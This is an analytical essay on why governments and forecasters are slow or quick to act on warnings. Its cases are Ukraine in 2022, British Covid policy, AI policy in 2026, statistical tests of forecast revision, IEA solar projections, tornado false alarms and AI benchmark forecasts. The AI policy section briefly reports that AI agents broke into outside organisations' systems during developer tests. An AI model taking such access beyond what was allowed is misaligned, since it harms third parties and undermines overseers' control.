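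On these figures, governments that believed the warning usually acted on it. But the researchers judged belief from public statements, and a government that doesn't want to send weapons has a reason to say publicly that war is unlikely. They also count Poland among the believers, although the man who ran its foreign intelligence service said in an interview for *The Phone Call* that the Poles had expected a limited attack in the east. It also isn't clear what German ministers had heard. Critics fault Germany's foreign intelligence service for weak warnings, while its officials say that ministers didn't listen (Michaels 2024, *Caught off guard?*).

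Norway and Romania believed the warning but sent only non-military help, because they feared escalation. The United States sent anti-tank missiles and other arms, but when Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon in November for more and better weapons, officials refused. Reznikov compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live; people pity him but won't buy him expensive medicine. The Americans were right about the invasion, but they held back partly because they wrongly expected Russia to win quickly at first and so saw less point in arming Ukraine.

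*Western Perceptions* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same study, recounts that the United States and Britain wanted to cut Russia off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, but allied governments set the idea aside for fear of the cost to Western businesses. Germany's governing parties also disagreed about sanctions on Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia. Waiting until after an invasion to impose any sanctions was easier to defend, because a threat of punishment loses its force once it is carried out.

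Many officials worried that sending weapons would give Putin a pretext for war. That was a legitimate reason to hold back if weapons would make war more likely, but only if he had not already decided to go to war. A government that thought he was bluffing was therefore more likely to find the argument convincing.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, doubted the warning of a full-scale invasion and feared that talk of one would cause panic and ruin the economy before any Russian soldiers crossed the border. He told the *Washington Post* in August 2022 that a public warning would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. He gave this explanation after the invasion had begun, and it makes him look better by leaving out his doubts, but the danger of panic was real.

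In January 2022 Germany offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets. Within three days of the invasion on 24 February, it had promised anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz had announced a special defence fund of €100 billion, about twice the annual defence budget. This jump fits the pattern Jones and Baumgartner describe. It was also close to a third-order change, because it went against German governments' decades-old belief that trade would restrain Russia.

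Sweijs and his colleagues attribute the earlier caution to seven psychological biases, including a lack of recent experience with large wars in Europe and too much experience with Russia's small ones. Biases this varied could explain almost any mistake. Sweijs and his colleagues also count avoiding politically damaging options as a bias, though a minister who does that may have fully understood the warning.

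### Britain and Covid-19, 2020

In February 2020 the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the new coronavirus and a great many would die. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, calls that February "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, Prime Minister Boris Johnson didn't chair any meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, and the Cabinet didn't meet during the half-term holiday.

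Ministers can know a worst-case figure without thinking it likely. Hallett found that ministers failed to appreciate the risk and relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, so the problem in February was at least partly that they had not revised their forecast. Meyer adds that officials had planned for influenza, and that many remembered being accused of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, which turned out much milder than expected. Experts also risk their credibility when they recommend something that ministers consider impossible. A lockdown at first seemed politically inconceivable, so officials gave it little serious study, but it became national policy within weeks.

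By mid-March ministers had clear advice that deaths would reach an intolerable level, and the lockdown followed on 23 March. Hallett reports that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure comes from modelling and depends on how far people would have cut their contacts without an order, as many had begun to do. But delay is plainly harmful in an epidemic. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week for better evidence has four times as many infections to deal with.

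Hallett, who doesn't favour lockdowns, thinks earlier and milder restrictions might have shortened the first one, or conceivably made it unnecessary. If she is right, the governments' reluctance to impose disruptive measures early left them with lockdown, the most disruptive measure, as their only option.

The autumn is a clearer case of ministers believing a warning but delaying strong action. They had lived through the first wave, they had much better data, and scientists had been predicting a second wave for months. On 21 September the government's scientific advisers suggested a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. Ministers in England chose weaker restrictions, but a national lockdown still began on 5 November. Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

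Hallett calls the repeated failings "inexcusable", but they weren't simple inertia, because ministers had considered another lockdown and disagreed with their advisers about how harmful it would be. They argued at the time that it would do too much damage to jobs, schooling and other medical care, and Hallett lists much the same harms herself. The better criticism is that they compared a short lockdown with no lockdown, when the inquiry's evidence suggests they should have compared it with a longer and more severe one a few weeks later.

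### AI policy in 2026

AI policy is harder to judge, because nobody knows yet whether the danger is as great as the people warning of it believe. In 2026, during tests run by their developers, AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' systems.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He also proposed that independent evaluators work inside the leading companies, and Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, supported that idea, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

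The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. In it, the companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor.

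Some states have gone further than the federal government. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027. But the governor signed it in December 2025, before the agents' break-ins, so it can't be a response to them.

The clearest change was in outsiders' access to the companies. Mother Jones reports that by November Anthropic had said it was giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Rules requiring independent audits were still developing slowly through state laws, the White House agreements and arguments in Congress, so the companies decided whom to let in.

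In Hall's terms, adding embedded evaluators and outside auditors is a second-order change, because they are new tools. Some developers paused particular training runs, but neither the accord nor New York's law limits how fast a company may improve its models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its review ran from mid-August to late October, which was too early to show whether Amodei's essay affected the company's pace.

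Some opponents of a slowdown doubted the forecast. They pointed out that recent progress had come with huge increases in money and computing power that might not continue, and that good results on simulated tests don't always carry over to real work. Trump's quoted remarks were instead about the drawbacks of restraint. Even if he misjudged those drawbacks or the danger, his refusal was not inertia, because inertia means that nobody has reconsidered the policy since the warning came, and he was answering a public proposal within weeks.

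A company can also accept the whole warning and still have a reason not to slow down alone. It would immediately lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and the world would be little safer if they carried on at full speed. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November, which made falling behind more expensive. Stronger evidence of danger might persuade sceptics, but a company that already accepts the warning needs some assurance that its competitors will slow down too.

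## How to tell resistance from justified steadiness

Economists can test whether forecasters respond properly to evidence without relying on anyone's later opinion of that evidence. The tests require only a record of what forecasters predicted and when, and for some tests, what happened. To judge a policy, you also need to know what the downsides of acting would have been.

### Revisions that anyone could predict

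In September a hospital planner forecasts that 20 flu patients will need beds in the second week of January. She raises the figure to 40 in October, 50 in November and 55 in December. In January, 60 patients arrive.

Each month she moved her forecast half of the remaining distance. If she does this every winter, a colleague who knows no medicine can improve her October forecast just by adding 20 to it.

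A forecast should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn. If the planner expects in October to raise her figure in November, she already has a reason to raise it. So her next revision should average zero, whichever direction her last one went. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, meaning that increases tended to follow increases and cuts to follow cuts. Some of the tests probably weren't independent, since oil prices affect the economy, but luck is still unlikely to explain 50 out of 51.

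A single series of revisions is much weaker evidence of resistance. The forecaster who gave three warnings their full weight also raised her forecast three times, from 10% to 75%, and she made no mistake. If increases and cuts are equally likely, three revisions in a row will all go in the same direction one time in four by chance.

Underreaction becomes visible over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each warning half the weight it deserves, her estimate of the risk stays too low, so the next piece of news tends to be worse than she expects and she has to raise her estimate again.

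### Measuring how much is missing

In 2015 the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed a test that also uses the outcome. They estimated this equation from many forecasts:

outcome − latest forecast = a + β × (latest forecast − previous forecast) + random error

The left-hand side is the error that remains after a revision. If β is zero, the revision doesn't help predict that error. If β is positive, forecasts that have just gone up tend to be still too low, and forecasts that have just come down tend to be still too high, so the forecaster underreacts. A negative β means that she overshoots. The hospital planner's figures give a β of exactly 1:

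| Latest forecast | Last revision | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +20 | 20 |
| 50 | +10 | 10 |
| 55 | +5 | 5 |

For the average forecast of American inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a β of about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to come in another 1.2 points above the new forecast. The forecast had therefore moved only about 45% of the way to the actual rate (1 divided by 2.2). Across 13 economic variables, their estimates of β averaged about 0.7.

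This result concerns the average forecast of dozens of economists, which can respond too little to news even when none of them resists it. Suppose ten economists all forecast inflation of 2%. Five of them read a wage survey that should raise their forecast to 3%, but they raise it to 3.5%. The other five haven't seen the survey and stay at 2%. The average is now 2.75%, which is below the 3% the survey justifies, even though everyone who saw the survey overreacted to it.

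Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this combination in two surveys of American professional forecasters, which covered 22 series including output, housing and interest rates. β was positive for the average forecast in 17 series and negative for individual forecasts in 14. But individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates.

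The result for individuals is also harder to establish, and economists agree about it much less than about the result for averages. A forecaster who types 3 when she means 2 will seem to have raised her forecast too far, so typing errors can look like overreaction. Bordalo and his colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions for one quarter with errors for another, and still found overreaction. But Jeff Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined surveys of American and European professionals and of American consumers, and concluded that individuals significantly underreact.

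Many experts may not have considered the news yet, so a minister who hears that the consensus has hardly moved shouldn't conclude that experts found the news unimportant.

### Testing for too much movement

When forecasters give probabilities, another test can detect both overreaction and underreaction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) starts from the idea that somebody who changes her mind a lot should, on average, be learning a lot.

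A forecast's movement can be measured by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. Its uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability, which is greatest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. For a forecaster who follows Bayes's rule, the expected movement between now and the day she learns the answer equals her uncertainty now.

Two tosses of a fair coin show how this works. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

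This lets us tell that somebody changes her mind too often, even if we don't know what news she read. But a single forecast has to swing a lot to show it. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. To exceed that, she would have to swing between 50% and 80% thirty times.

The same test can never show from a single forecast that somebody moved too little. An analyst might give a coup a 10% chance and keep that number until the day the coup happens or becomes impossible. Her numbers would be the same whether she had ignored a dozen warnings or there had been nothing to learn before that day. To tell which is true, somebody has to examine the evidence she had, or collect enough of her forecasts to see whether events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time.

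Calibration alone isn't sufficient either. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence. Given that evidence, events she rates 80% likely happen 80% of the time, so her record looks excellent. But her forecasts keep swinging without ever becoming more certain, which the movement test detects.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 volunteers who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. Volunteers who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a habit. In a large sports betting market, by contrast, movement was close to the right amount after Augenblick and Rabin removed very short-term fluctuations.

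In one of the largest collections of political forecasts, forecasters typically revised too much. This fits the card experiment in which Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreacted to weak evidence, since most daily news about a distant event is weak evidence. The test can't distinguish people who exaggerate each news item from people who forget what they knew before, because both revise too much. The result is also an average, so some volunteers may have clung to a bad forecast while others revised theirs after every headline.

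### Why economists miss recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts of economic growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually recognised that a recession year would be worse than normal, but they badly underestimated how much worse until the year was almost over. Private economists and official bodies made practically the same forecasts. The average private forecast had predicted only five of 153 recessions by April of the preceding year, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019).

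The International Monetary Fund did little better. The economist Andrew Brigden counted 111 recessions that the Fund forecast in the spring of the year they occurred, fewer than a quarter of those that happened.

The count of five recessions predicted out of 153 mostly reflects how economists publish forecasts. The study covers about 1,450 country-years, so a recession occurs in roughly one year in ten. An economist who sees worrying signs might correctly raise her estimate of the chance to 30%. If she has to publish a single figure for growth, it will probably still be positive, and she will be recorded as missing the recession. But if she gives each of ten countries a 30% chance and three have recessions, her estimates matched the outcomes.

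The slow cuts to growth forecasts during recession years are also weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. Years that ended in recession are mostly years in which the news was bad, so even forecasters who used the available information perfectly would have started too high in most of them and cut their forecasts in steps as the news arrived. Nordhaus's rule that revisions shouldn't follow a pattern applies to all years together, not to a group of years chosen by their outcome.

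Forecasters also revised slowly in ordinary years, and they missed strong booms as well as recessions. These two findings are more useful, because forecasters who were merely reluctant to announce bad news should have been quick to announce good news. An and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" for Nordhaus's view that people are slow to absorb news of either kind, and that description seems about right. Forecasters may also avoid large revisions to protect their reputations, since clients can mistake frequent swings for incompetence. In that case, the economist has changed her mind but hasn't fully revised her published forecast.

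### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency, which advises its member countries on energy, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. For many years its projections of solar power were far too low. In 2015 Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell compared old editions with what had happened. In the 2010 edition's central scenario, the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. It actually reached that level in January 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had more than ten times as much.

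Fell had helped to write Germany's law subsidising renewable energy, so he had an interest in showing that the agency was too pessimistic. But anyone can check the numbers, and the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra later drew a well-known chart of the same pattern. In edition after edition, the agency forecast that the amount of solar power installed each year would stay roughly level. Installations kept growing, and in the next edition the agency forecast that they would level off again, this time at a higher level.

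The agency replies that its scenarios aren't forecasts. The central one described what would happen under policies already adopted or announced, and governments kept adding more. This is a fair defence of the agency's honesty. If someone predicts sales of 100 unless you cut the price, and you cut it, sales of 150 don't prove her wrong. But new policies explain only part of the gap, because panels also became cheaper much faster than the agency had assumed.

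The agency also publishes five-year outlooks for renewable power that it does call forecasts. In 2022 it raised its five-year growth forecast by almost 30%, its largest upward revision up to then, and raised it again in 2023. Solar made up most of the expected growth. In 2025 it cut its forecast for renewable growth to 2030 by about 5%, largely because of policy changes in the United States.

A good forecaster could produce such a long run of increases if she thought there was a small chance each year of a crash in the solar industry. Each year without a crash would be mildly good news and would justify a small increase. Those increases would have to balance the rare, large cut that a crash would bring. But the agency's increases were big, and the cut in 2025 was small.

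The solar record is therefore good evidence that users of the *Outlook* could have improved on its forecasts by expecting the next edition to be higher, but it is weaker evidence about forecasters in general. Projections for 2020, 2025 and 2030 that all miss the same boom should count as a single mistake, and the same problem applies to forecasts of AI progress. The solar case is also well known because the error was so large. If an agency had forecast a boom in a technology that then failed, fewer people would have charted its error.

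The agency probably resisted revising its frame more than its numbers. It updated its starting point each year as the new installation figures came in, but it seldom revised the assumption that growth was about to stop.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether to act on a forecast also depends on costs. The simplest rule compares two amounts:

act if probability × avoidable loss > cost of acting

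The probability threshold for acting is the cost of acting divided by the loss it would avoid. A fruit grower can run heaters in her orchard overnight for £1,000. If a frost would destroy £20,000 of blossom and the heaters would save all of it, her threshold is 5%. If they would save only half, or £10,000, her threshold is 10%.

Suppose the forecast gives a 5% chance of frost on each of 100 nights and she runs the heaters every time, at a total cost of £100,000. Frost comes on about five nights, when the heaters save £100,000 of blossom in total. She breaks even, although about 95 of the 100 alarms were false. A 5% chance is therefore the point at which running the heaters starts to pay, even though a neighbour who saw her burn fuel on so many mild nights might call her hysterical.

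The same arithmetic can justify ignoring a much more probable danger. The couple who keep their garden wedding despite a 70% chance of rain are right to do so if they would pay £3,000 to avoid getting wet and the hall costs £2,500. At those prices, the hall is worth hiring only if the chance of rain is above 83%.

Woocher expects analysts and policymakers to get this calculation wrong in opposite directions. Analysts who look for coups will remember those that happened better than those that nearly did, so they will tend to overestimate the risk. Policymakers have to accept a small, certain loss now to avoid a large, uncertain one later, and people dislike certain losses so much that they often risk the larger one. A minister who discounts a warning may therefore be sensibly correcting for an office that overestimates risk, or she may just be avoiding the immediate loss. A record of how often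 that office's past warnings came true would help her tell which, but Woocher notes that policymakers mostly judge past warnings by intuition.

### Misses and false alarms

The grower can't choose to have fewer false alarms and change nothing else. If she waits for stronger signs of frost before lighting the heaters, she will miss more frosts. Here are three policies she might follow over 1,000 spring nights, 20 of them frosty, with invented figures:

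| Policy | Alarms | False alarms | Missed frosts | Fuel plus lost blossom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for strong signs | 12 | 4 | 12 | £252,000 |
| Act on moderate signs | 50 | 35 | 5 | £150,000 |
| Act on faint signs | 200 | 181 | 1 | £220,000 |

Acting on moderate signs costs her the least, although 70% of those alarms are false. If she waits for strong signs, she is right most often when she acts, but this costs her the most. Acting on faint signs catches four more frosts than acting on moderate ones but adds 150 alarms. Under 3% of those extra alarms are correct, which is below her threshold of 5%.

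Better information could reduce both misses and false alarms. Without it, moving the threshold for raising an alarm reduces one only by increasing the other. An inquiry into a disaster examines a miss and tends to recommend more alarms. After a costly evacuation for a storm that turned away, people demand fewer. Neither group can tell from a single case whether the threshold was wrong.

### Do false alarms cost trust?

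This arithmetic leaves out how a false alarm affects the next warning. The grower lights her own heaters, but a weather service needs other people to listen. If they stop listening after enough false alarms, each false alarm does more harm than a night's disruption.

The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004. Where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, tornadoes of similar strength killed and injured more people. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They also found that longer notice before a tornado reduced deaths by about as much as false alarms increased them. They therefore doubted that the weather service could reduce casualties just by issuing warnings more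 or less readily.

Deaths are a better measure than survey answers. But counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured.

Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people about how they had responded to real tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action, but their beliefs about the share of false alarms in their county were unrelated to the actual share. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto reported on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything,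 more likely to say they took shelter.

If residents don't know how often their local warnings are wrong, it's hard to see how that rate could make them complacent. They might copy neighbours who have learned to ignore the sirens, or something else about those counties might explain the deaths. The effect may well be real, but it seems smaller and less reliable than in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

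An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) suggests that people respond better to warnings that include probabilities. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. Someone who has been told there is a 20% chance of freezing has less reason to feel deceived when it doesn't freeze.

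The threshold for acting can also account for lost trust. Suppose acting costs 1, the avoidable loss is 20, and each false alarm adds 0.5 in damage because people become less willing to respond next time. The threshold then rises from 5% to about 7%. On those figures, an official who is worried about false alarms can justify waiting for somewhat better evidence, but not waiting until she is sure.

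### A checklist

These questions can help to diagnose why somebody hasn't changed course after a warning:

1. What probability did she give before the warning, and what does she give now? If she never wrote one down, ask for one before the outcome is known.
2. What likelihood ratio would she give the evidence? If her answer implies a larger revision than she made, she is resisting the evidence by her own standards. If she thinks the evidence is worthless, ask what evidence would move her. A person with no answer is probably protecting a frame.
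3. Do her past forecasts tend to move repeatedly in the same direction across many questions, including ones where nothing dramatic happened? If so, she probably underreacts. If they swing back and forth without settling, pressing her to respond faster will make her worse.
4. What would acting cost, and how much loss would it avoid? If her probability is below the resulting threshold, she is being reasonably cautious, even if the danger later arrives. If it is above the threshold and she still won't act, she is resisting a change of policy.
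5. Do she and her critics disagree about the probability or about the costs? If they all say 20% but she puts the threshold at 40% and they put it at 10%, more evidence of danger may not settle the argument. They should compare their estimates of the costs, and ask who would pay them.

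## How forecasts of AI progress have been revised since 2021

Since 2021, forecasters have predicted what scores AI systems would reach on specific tests by specific dates. Many of those dates have passed, and some of the forecasters have since made new forecasts. AI progress is therefore one of the few subjects outside economics where we can check whether people who were wrong revised their views, and whether they revised them enough.

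### What the forecasters were predicting

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and an AI model's score is usually the share it solves. MATH, for example, contains problems from mathematics competitions. Scores are easy to check, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that some models have been trained on the problems.

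METR instead measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, then gives the same tasks to the model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% time horizon of only about three hours.

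The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. At the start of 2026 the best model scored 154, and the top score had been rising by about 15 points a year.

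### Forecasts and outcomes

The earliest forecasts below come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, set up in August 2021 and reviewed in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022). Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with what happened. Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher now at METR, made her own forecasts in January 2026.

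| Forecasters | What they forecast | Central forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Contest, 2021 | MMLU (multiple-choice exams), June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Survey, about the end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Same survey | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same survey | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
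| Same survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same survey | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Same survey | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming), end of 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
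| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 12 hours by February |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

More of these forecasts were too low than too high, but the errors vary widely in size, and the 2025 survey's forecasts were fairly accurate for most of its benchmarks.

### After the first big miss

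Steinhardt's contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. That day, Google published a model that scored 50.3%. The previous record was still about 7%, so the forecast would have been slightly too high if Google had published a day later.

Despite the coincidence, their forecast was poor, because they had given a score as high as 50% almost no chance. Better-resourced forecasters were surprised too. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Hypermind's forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU and on a test of understanding video. On the contest's fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can still recognise pictures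 altered to fool it, progress was somewhat slower than they expected.

In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected scores above 50% on MATH by 2025. After their forecasts missed, he registered his own for June 2023 and gave his reasons. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that MATH scores reached 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, while MMLU scores were somewhat above his median for that benchmark. He had revised by about the right amount, although two questions are limited evidence. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did.

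Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his forecasts. They did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing advances would already have given 74.2%. They may have improved more on MATH because their 2022 error there was larger, at 38 points too low compared with 11 on MMLU. Some forecasters may also never have returned to update their forecasts. One reader asked whether the 2023 figures included forecasts left unchanged from the previous year, which would make the average lag even if every active forecaster had revised correctly.

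The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, let participants revise their forecasts after debating each other. The superforecasters first gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, though Google's model reached 50% at about that time. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final round, after at least one participant had cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. But a year later, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast.

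The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 questions with known outcomes, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on those 38, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, so the superforecasters had revised in the right direction but not far enough.

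### An overreaction in the 2025 survey

The AI Digest was still collecting forecasts when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 24% of FrontierMath, up from a previous record of 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the score that models reached at the end of 2025, while the median made after it was about 10% too high. The overall median of 40% came close to the actual score partly because it combined these two groups.

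Most of the respondents probably answered only once, so these figures can't show how much any individual revised their forecast. But the reviewer at Epoch AI admits that he overreacted to o3. In May 2025 he expected scores clearly above 50% by December, and thought even 75% was reasonable. Part of the problem was that o3's score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test. When Epoch tested o3, it got 18.7%. People tend to give too much weight to noisy signals such as company announcements.

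The survey also asked respondents for ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, so they were slightly too wide. On revenue, only 58% did. Respondents may have been misled by a starting figure that was several months old, but correcting it doesn't remove the error. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected it to double or triple. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

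The AI Digest recruited its forecasters mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so the group as a whole was not sceptical. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. A year of benchmark results therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the long run.

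### Asking the same people twice

LEAP is more useful for studying revision because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. In late 2025, the experts' median forecast for the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro was 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts expected.

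A reader of that report pointed out how few problems were involved. The set had 15 hard problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that combined total, which makes the jump less impressive as a measure of what AI could do. But this does little to excuse the forecast, because the panel was predicting the best single model's score, which rose from one problem to five.

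In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked experts and superforecasters to rate AI's effect on society by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 participants with those they gave nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their answer by less than one level, while 15% raised it by at least one level and 11% lowered it by at least one.

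The same people revised their forecasts upwards, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. Nobody can say whether they revised enough, because nobody knows how much a year of surprising test scores should change an estimate of AI's importance in 2040.

Their answers about time horizons are easier to check. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave even odds that some model would reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the longest would reach 8 hours in about 17 months, in autumn 2027. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown or didn't extend the trend. During the survey, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which moved the extrapolated date up to early 2027.

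### Dates that moved the other way

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers' estimates of when it will arrive have changed a lot. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

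Those are very large revisions for one year's news. The 69-year gap between the two medians also shows how loosely people hold such dates, since machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Different people answered each survey, so the change between surveys doesn't show how much any one researcher revised their forecast.

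More than 1,000 researchers answered AI Impacts' next survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In the month the survey came out, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that full validation of the proof could take years. If the proof holds, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Todd himself had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

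Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, moved their median date for the first general AI system later, from roughly 2030 in 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026, even though AI had beaten forecasts on several benchmarks in the meantime. Several well-known individuals also moved their dates later during 2025, including the researchers of the AI Futures Project, who moved theirs earlier again in 2026. There are three possible defences of moving the dates later, although it looks at first like a refusal to take in the evidence.

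The simplest explanation for the later forecasts is that time passed. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year will always put the median about six and a half years away. After a year without AGI, she should move her date one year later, even if she has learned nothing else. This explains some of the shift to later dates since 2025, but probably not all of it, and record benchmark scores should have moved her date earlier.

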